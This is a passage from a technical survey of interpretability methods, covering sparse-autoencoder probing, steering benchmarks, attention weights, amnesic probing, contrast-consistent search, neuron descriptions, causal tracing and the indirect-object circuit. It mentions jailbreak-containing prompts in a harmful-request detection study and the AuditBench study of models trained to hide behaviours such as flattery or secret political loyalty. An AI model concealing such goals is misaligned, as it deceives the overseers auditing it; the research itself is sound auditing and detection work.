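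SAE features did better than logistic regression in one comparison, which used CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A single feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its output often conflicted with the CoLA labels. A majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the label and the vote conflicted, plausibly because a probe with one input has little capacity to learn labelling mistakes.

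Some of the same researchers had informally published more favourable results a few months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative". The researchers also tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time, but it was not statistically significant. However, they present probing as a proxy for usefulness, and acknowledge that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing.

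### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which closely examined one practical task. The task was to train a probe to recognise when a user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied.

The training set for the probes had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply. A second set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks absent from the training data. It also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

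A linear probe on the raw activations handled unfamiliar prompts better than probes on a few SAE features. The team had expected the reverse, because they thought a probe with only a few features would have less room for accidental patterns. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and also did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

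Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 with the chat-trained SAE). The SAE therefore discards some of the information that a probe needs to generalise.

The test was somewhat unfair to SAEs. While inspecting SAE features, the team had noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, and the linear probe benefited from this. The baseline's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for improvement, but the SAE probes did not match it.

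The reason is unclear. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help much. The dictionary may also lack some of the necessary features, or contain accidental patterns alongside the real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes. The experiment and other groups' negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

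Linear probes do not always generalise reliably either. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies activations of the form $\mathbf{y} = W\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the strengths of the concepts. If $W$ keeps all the information in $\mathbf{z}$, any label that is linear in $\mathbf{z}$ is also linear in $\mathbf{y}$, but this is not necessarily true when there are more concepts than dimensions. In one design, the training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Linear probes fail on such unseen combinations. The paper recommends improving sparse coding instead of abandoning it, for example by solving for the active features separately on each input.

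### AxBench and the value of labels

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on concept detection and on steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes so that its text includes a given concept. They used two layers from each of two Gemma-2 chat models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatically written labels for published SAE features, so each had an assigned SAE feature. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test set included difficult negatives, in which a word related to the concept was used in a different sense.

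One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{\mathbf{h} \in H^+}\mathbf{h} - \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{\mathbf{h} \in H^-}\mathbf{h}$$

A researcher detects the concept by taking the dot product of a new activation with $\mathbf{w}$, and steers by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations. To evaluate steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

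| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, assigned feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights.

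The SAE's assigned feature scored far below the leading methods on detection, but unlike the SAE, those methods had labelled examples. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best feature in the dictionary, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap to difference-in-means. So the original comparison mostly measured the value of labels, along with the quality of the automatic descriptions, to which Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance.

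The bag-of-words method, which counts the words in a text and uses no information from inside the network, still scored 0.914 on detection. The vocabulary of the synthetic examples evidently reveals the concept. A detection score of 0.92 or 0.94 on this data is therefore weak evidence about what the network represents, whichever method produced it.

In steering, the SAE feature chosen using labels did slightly worse than the assigned one. The linear probe steered worse than either, although it was nearly the best detector. Steering along a direction that separates two sets of texts does not necessarily make a model switch from writing one kind to writing the other.

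Prompting had the best steering score by a wide margin. Anyone who wants text about baseball can ask for it, so a steering method has to offer something that prompting does not. But chat models are extensively trained to follow instructions. Difference-in-means is a better comparison for testing the claim that SAEs find directions that influence the output, because it intervenes at the same place. The SAE also scored lower than difference-in-means, though by much less.

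Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because the features had poor labels. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches per forum after some filtering, and steered Gemma-2-9B with them. On several forums the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better. The features came close to prompting on how well the text included the concept, which suggests that many of the new labels were right.

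This improves on the original SAE scores, but they can't be compared directly with the LoRA scores, because Jørgensen and Hansen used popular tags with a well-matched feature, whereas the LoRA scores came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting scores also rose on the new concepts, possibly because simpler labels are easier for the model to follow. The result limits the claim that SAEs steer badly to cases where the feature labels are unreliable, but it doesn't show that SAEs would match LoRA on the same concepts.

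Prompting is no longer the best method in every AxBench setting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an activation-steering method to imitate the effect of a prompt, and the method beats prompting on one layer of each model. On the smaller model, its responses are noticeably less relevant to the user's request. The method does not use an SAE, so the result supports activation steering in general.

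Mismatched comparisons have continued to appear. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a supervised linear classifier had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.998 on a small image dataset. The best combinations of SAE features scored 0.897 and 0.752, depending on the design. The paper notes that the methods had different supervision, and the classifier was scored on its own training data. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for making a Llama model answer in a chosen language, in which difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. Both versions used labels, but their best settings were at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

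### Discovering unknown concepts

In all of these SAE tests, researchers chose a concept first and then tested how well a method detected or produced it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs should not be expected to excel at this and are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and good methods for finding a known concept already exist.

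Their main example is a method that Movva and others developed for generating hypotheses. Given thousands of headlines and the engagement each received, it trains an SAE on numerical representations of the text, selects the features that predict engagement, and has a language model describe each one, for example as "mentions a protest". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models and prompting a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

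Unreliable features also do less damage when generating hypotheses than in a detector, where each miss is an error. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that protests attract readers, the researcher can label the headlines for protests directly and test the relationship without the SAE, even if the feature missed half the protest headlines. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), an economics paper, uses SAEs to generate hypotheses for similar reasons.

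Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the negative results had appeared, so it explains those results but did not predict them. It does imply that SAEs should beat simple methods at discovery, and later studies provide some evidence on that. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for differences between the responses of language models. When many models were compared, SAEs produced valid hypotheses more often than methods based only on a language model, but with two models the results were similar.

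*SAE-Audit* (2026) used SAE features to predict whether clinical trials would be completed, and compared them with single neurons and a random dictionary, a control similar to the frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues. The names given to SAE features passed verification significantly more often than those for either alternative. The SAE probe was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than the neuron probe, but only 1.8 points more accurate than the random-dictionary probe, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.9. These results fit Peng and colleagues' argument fairly well, because the SAE's clearest advantage over the random dictionary was in features that people could name.

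Other results are less favourable. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose hypotheses and run experiments to test them. In a comparison that included the SAE-based method for generating hypotheses, this system had the highest accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and test set.

Fair baselines are also harder to design for discovery, because an answer is easier to find once somebody knows it. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that the machine-written texts in one dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. They then ran a logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded mostly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. They could have found the problem with the probe, but they found it with the SAE first.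 Smith and colleagues say much the same about their question marks, and doubt that they would have noticed them from linear probes alone.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer from the investigator. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% when it could also have another model write many varied text openings for the target to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

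This is the most direct evidence against the discovery defence, though it concerns only one way of using SAEs. The tool showed the agent the most active features on 50 generic prompts. A political loyalty that affects only certain conversations may not show up on those prompts. The more successful tool let the agent suggest what kinds of text to try. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes failed to use a tool's evidence even when it pointed to the right behaviour.

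## Causal tests of claims that rested on correlation

Even when a linear probe detects a concept better than a sparse autoencoder does, the network may not use that concept. Control tasks cannot show whether it does, because they only check whether the probe learned the task by itself.

Consider a tiny network that classifies film reviews. Its last activation has two coordinates. The first, $a$, is 1 for favourable wording and −1 for unfavourable wording. The second, $b$, is 1 if the review mentions the director and −1 if it doesn't. The output score is

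$$s = 3a + 0b$$

A probe can read $b$ perfectly, yet changing $b$ never changes the score. Suppose 90% of the reviews that mention the director are favourable and 90% of the others are unfavourable. Then $b$ predicts the network's verdict 90% of the time, and anyone who looked only at correlations would conclude that the network relies on mentions of the director.

Setting $b$ to zero would expose the mistake, but in a real network researchers don't know the direction of $b$ in advance and have to estimate it from data. They might use the difference in means between reviews with and without a mention. Here that difference is (1.6, 2), which points partly along $a$ because the two properties are correlated. Removing this direction from a favourable review that mentions the director therefore reduces $a$ as well, from 1 to about 0.12, and the score falls from 3 to about 0.37. Causal tests can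 therefore mislead too, because this result makes it look as if the network used $b$.

### Attention weights

In many text classifiers of the 2010s, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ for each word. An attention layer gave each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier based its decision on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t \mathbf{h}_t$. Papers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and presented the highlighted words as the reasons for the decision.

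*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting the word. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were around 0.1. On almost every dataset, the gradient and deletion measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

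When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the correlation was lower in the recurrent network because its hidden state at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words. A high weight at that position is therefore not necessarily a high weight on that word.

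They then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", with the same output. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the output.

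Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the alternative weights. A film review in the dataset has 179 words on average, so the search had 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve. It also started afresh for every text. A trained network computes its weights from the text, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the weights they found. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, a real alternative explanation has to come from a second model that makes the same predictions across a whole dataset while attending to different words. They tried to train such models by minimising

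$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_a \,\Vert\, \boldsymbol{\alpha}_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. The first term is the difference between their predictions. The second rewards the new model for attending differently, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to match an original model's predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, although the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. On IMDb, the new model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, and its F1 score was no worse. Its attention weights differed by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405, where the maximum is 0.693. Two networks can therefore make nearly the same predictions with substantially different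 attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the classifiers needed attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news datasets. Shuffling attention weights is a weak test of attention as an explanation if the model barely needs those weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets.

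Finally, they gave the weights to a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. Its F1 scores depended on where the weights came from:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
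| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than the ones the simple classifier learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were worse than equal weights on both film datasets, but as good as the original ones on anaemia. The diabetes result is hard to interpret because the alternative model's F1 score had fallen to 0.690 at this setting of $\lambda$. The test shows that the weights are useful to another classifier, but not that the original model relied on the highlighted words.

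The narrower claim is that attention weights carry some information about importance, but a heatmap is not the only account of a prediction that fits the model's behaviour. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a heatmap may still be a plausible explanation for people, even if it isn't a faithful one. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested this with human subjects, and its results did not support using attention as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the 2019 debate relied mainly on experiments, and takes a mathematical approach instead.

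More recent work on language models tends to make the weaker claim about attention from the start. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word they were told not to use. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. The paper cautions that attention indicates where information may flow but does not directly show what the model uses.

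### Removing grammar from BERT

Probes can read parts of speech and sentence structure from BERT's activations, but this doesn't show that BERT uses them to predict words. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing a property from the activations and measuring how much BERT's predictions worsened. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier with weights $W$ to detect the property. It then applies a projection $P$ with $WP = 0$, which deletes every direction the classifier used. It repeats these steps until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

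Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. As a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. All figures are percentages:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
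| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal (a rank correlation of about 0.09), although six is a small sample.

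In these runs BERT could see the word it was predicting. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word hidden, as it is in BERT's training. Removing information about where phrases end now lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removing the phrase information from a middle layer had a larger effect than removing it from the last layer. The results therefore support the claim that phrase boundaries are readable but unused at one point in the network, but not the broader claim that BERT never uses them.

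BERT's predictions clearly depended on part-of-speech information. When Elazar and colleagues removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some of the sentences they inspected, its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

In a second control, Elazar and colleagues supplied the removed labels again and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to account for the damage. But the film-review network would pass this control without ever having used $b$. The removal leaves a mixture of $a$ and $b$, so an output layer that also receives $b$ can compute $a$. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove correlated properties, and call the removed information an approximation of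 the property of interest.

The larger problem was how much INLP deletes. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment for the first three properties in the table. Word accuracy was 8.7% after INLP removed grammatical relations and 4.7% after the removal of equally many random directions. For detailed parts of speech, the figures were 14.6% and 4.9%. Removing random directions did more damage in both cases, so by the rules of the method, neither result is evidence that BERT uses the property.

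The random control became nearly meaningless in the rerun, which removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for detailed parts of speech from BERT activations that have only 768 dimensions. Random directions hardly overlap, so removing that many leaves little or nothing of the activation.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP with two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all other labels. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property while distorting the activations less than INLP. Both methods passed the random control for all three properties. Removing grammatical relations left word accuracy at 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, compared with about 94% when random directions were removed.

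The claim that BERT uses grammar to predict words therefore holds, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. Most of the original 87-point drop for grammatical relations came from deleting other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. They also counted 125 citations of INLP since 2024 in papers that mention neither alternative.

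### Contrast-consistent search

An ordinary probe for truth needs questions whose answers people already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements: "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It records the model's activations for both, and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from one set and the average "No" activation from the other, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe that outputs a probability $p$ for each statement, by minimising the average over all questions of

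$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term of the probe's training loss is zero when its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term prevents the probe from always outputting 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would have this structure.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the best evidence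 that CCS finds what a model "knows" rather than what it outputs came from a single model.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Let $h(q)$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, coded as 1 or 0. Consider a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The first term of the loss becomes $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second becomes $\min\{h, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$, because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always zero. A probe for whether a question has an even number of letters therefore gets the same loss of zero as a perfect probe for truth.

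The proof shows only that such functions exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute them, and training may not find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what CCS learns in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review, and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probe's accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, or chance. In many runs, it instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, failed in the same way.

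A more realistic prompt added a character's opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. All three methods (CCS, PCA and k-means) predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A T5 model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. In a third test, the prompt included a statement that Alice always answers wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answers to questions about companies, while PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate.

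Farquhar and colleagues warn that in the second test a probe could get the same result by checking whether "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, so it may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Either explanation is equally damaging to CCS, because in both cases the probe tracks something other than truth.

The accuracy figures of Burns and colleagues stand, and Farquhar and colleagues also got high accuracy with ordinary prompts, but they overturned the explanation for it. PCA ignores the consistency requirement, yet its predictions largely agreed with those of CCS. Scott Emmons had already calculated from the original paper's figures that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS. CCS seems to find truth mainly because the pairs of opposite statements make it prominent in the activations, and seems to fail when something else is more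 prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a variant of the method in response to this problem. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

### Descriptions of neurons

CCS relied on a training loss as a stand-in for knowledge, and research on individual neurons similarly relied on a correlation. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 pieces of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

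OpenAI generated and scored descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Most scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI also acknowledged in its summary that the descriptions capture a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Let $E$ be the test examples that fit the description, and $A$ those on which the neuron is active. Then

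$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

The original score missed such errors because of how it sampled text. It used ten excerpts, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "2000 and 2001", but it responds only to "2000". The first five excerpts will all contain "2000". The error shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is

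$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The description will almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

Huang and colleagues applied a stricter standard than OpenAI had claimed to meet, because they counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's claim was only about the strongest activations. The low recall may therefore partly reflect weak activations that OpenAI did not intend the descriptions to cover. The precision is harder to explain this way, because about a third of the examples that fitted a description did not activate the neuron at all.

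Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons that GPT-4 had described affect GPT-2 XL's output in the way the descriptions imply. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2000 is". If some neurons represent the year, copying their activations from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. The neurons selected using GPT-4's descriptions were about as effective as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better.

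A third way of choosing neurons worked far better. Huang and colleagues selected neurons that were active on the relevant words in the test prompts and inactive on other words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. This method also uses only correlation, which can be a good guide to what a neuron does and worked here because they measured it on the inputs the task depends on. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that a single neuron may be too small a unit to describe, even when the description is accurate.

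Researchers now apply the same procedure to sparse autoencoders. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its version could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 to $8,500, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But the problem with the scores remains, since similar scores often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones in the 2025 study by Heap and colleagues.

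### Tracing and editing facts

An intervention can also serve as a stand-in for something else. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times:

1. The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save its activations.
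2. They add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. They run the noisy version again but restore one saved activation.

The effect of that activation is the amount of probability that the correct answer regains.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

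They tested this by editing weights. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory that returns a value when given a key. It computes a key $\mathbf{k}_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $\mathbf{v}_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{T}, \qquad \text{with } \Lambda \text{ chosen so that } \hat{W}\mathbf{k}_* = \mathbf{v}_*$$

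where $C$ describes how keys usually vary, which keeps interference with other facts small. In one standard test, 99.8% of edits produced the new answer. The success of edits in the layers that tracing had pointed to seemed to confirm that the facts were there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit individual facts. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each one in nine different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change in layers where its tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

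Edit success varied little, so tracing had little variation to explain. On average, edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement in every layer tested except the last, so much of that 94.7% probably reflects failures in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, models and measures of success. The high success rate also weakens the original argument, because if edits work in almost every layer, a successful edit in layer 6 is little evidence that the fact was stored there.

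An edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". If an edit makes a later layer add 10 to the score for "Paris", the answer changes even though the early layer still adds 3 to "Seattle". Successful edits show which weights can change an answer, but those weights need not be in the layers where tracing finds activations that carry enough information to restore it.

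Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. The results of Hase and colleagues fit this conjecture fairly well, but the results also extend beyond the middle layers and remove the reason for using tracing to choose among layers.

The tracing measurements remain valid, and ROME still edits facts successfully. Hase and colleagues consider tracing a reasonable way to study how a model processes facts. They also tried a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit must make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing effects did relate to editing success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing layers by their tracing effects. The original finding is best classed as reinterpreted, since tracing shows where restoring information helps the model recover, which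 Meng and colleagues had read as evidence of where to edit.

Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found larger effects in the first MLP, and so edited that one.

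## Reanalyses that varied the intervention

Meng and colleagues removed information from a network using random noise, and Wang and colleagues used average activations, but either group could have used zeros. A result that changes a great deal under another reasonable choice partly reflects the procedure rather than the network. By 2024 the Mary circuit was the most studied circuit in any language model, so it was the natural place to look for such changes.

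### The indirect object circuit

Mary is the indirect object in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary", and researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. They sorted the 26 heads into seven types:

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
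- Previous token heads and induction heads do the same job in pairs. A previous token head marks the word after the first "John" as following that name, and an induction head at the second "John" finds the mark.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the final "to". They steer the name movers away from "John", mostly by passing on its position in the opening clause.
- Name movers attend to the remaining name and raise its score.
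- Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Backup name movers copy the name when the name movers are missing.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the choice of ablation. If a name mover attends only to one name, its weights put that name among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The proposed algorithm also implies that the model should make more errors when both names occur twice. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

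Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by ablating every head outside it. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model. Closely matching the full model's logit difference therefore does not show that a circuit is complete.

### One circuit, many scores

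The 87% is a measure of faithfulness. Let $d_M(x)$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $x$, and $d_C(x)$ the logit difference when only the circuit is intact. There are two natural ways to average over prompts:

$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]}, \qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)}\right]$$

They can give very different answers, as in this invented example with three prompts:

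| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 400% |
| Average | 3.4 | 2.83 | 185% |

The ratio of the means is 2.83/3.4, or 83%, while the mean of the ratios is 185%. The third prompt causes the gap, because the full model scores the two names almost equally there, so a small absolute error becomes a large percentage. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the means. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calculated both for the real circuit and found that the mean of the ratios was substantially higher.

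The ablation itself involves six more choices:

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Layers, heads, neurons, SAE features | Heads |
| Part to replace | A unit's whole output (node), one connection (edge), or a full path from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt (resampling) | Average |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified |
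| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to a corrupted one | Remove |
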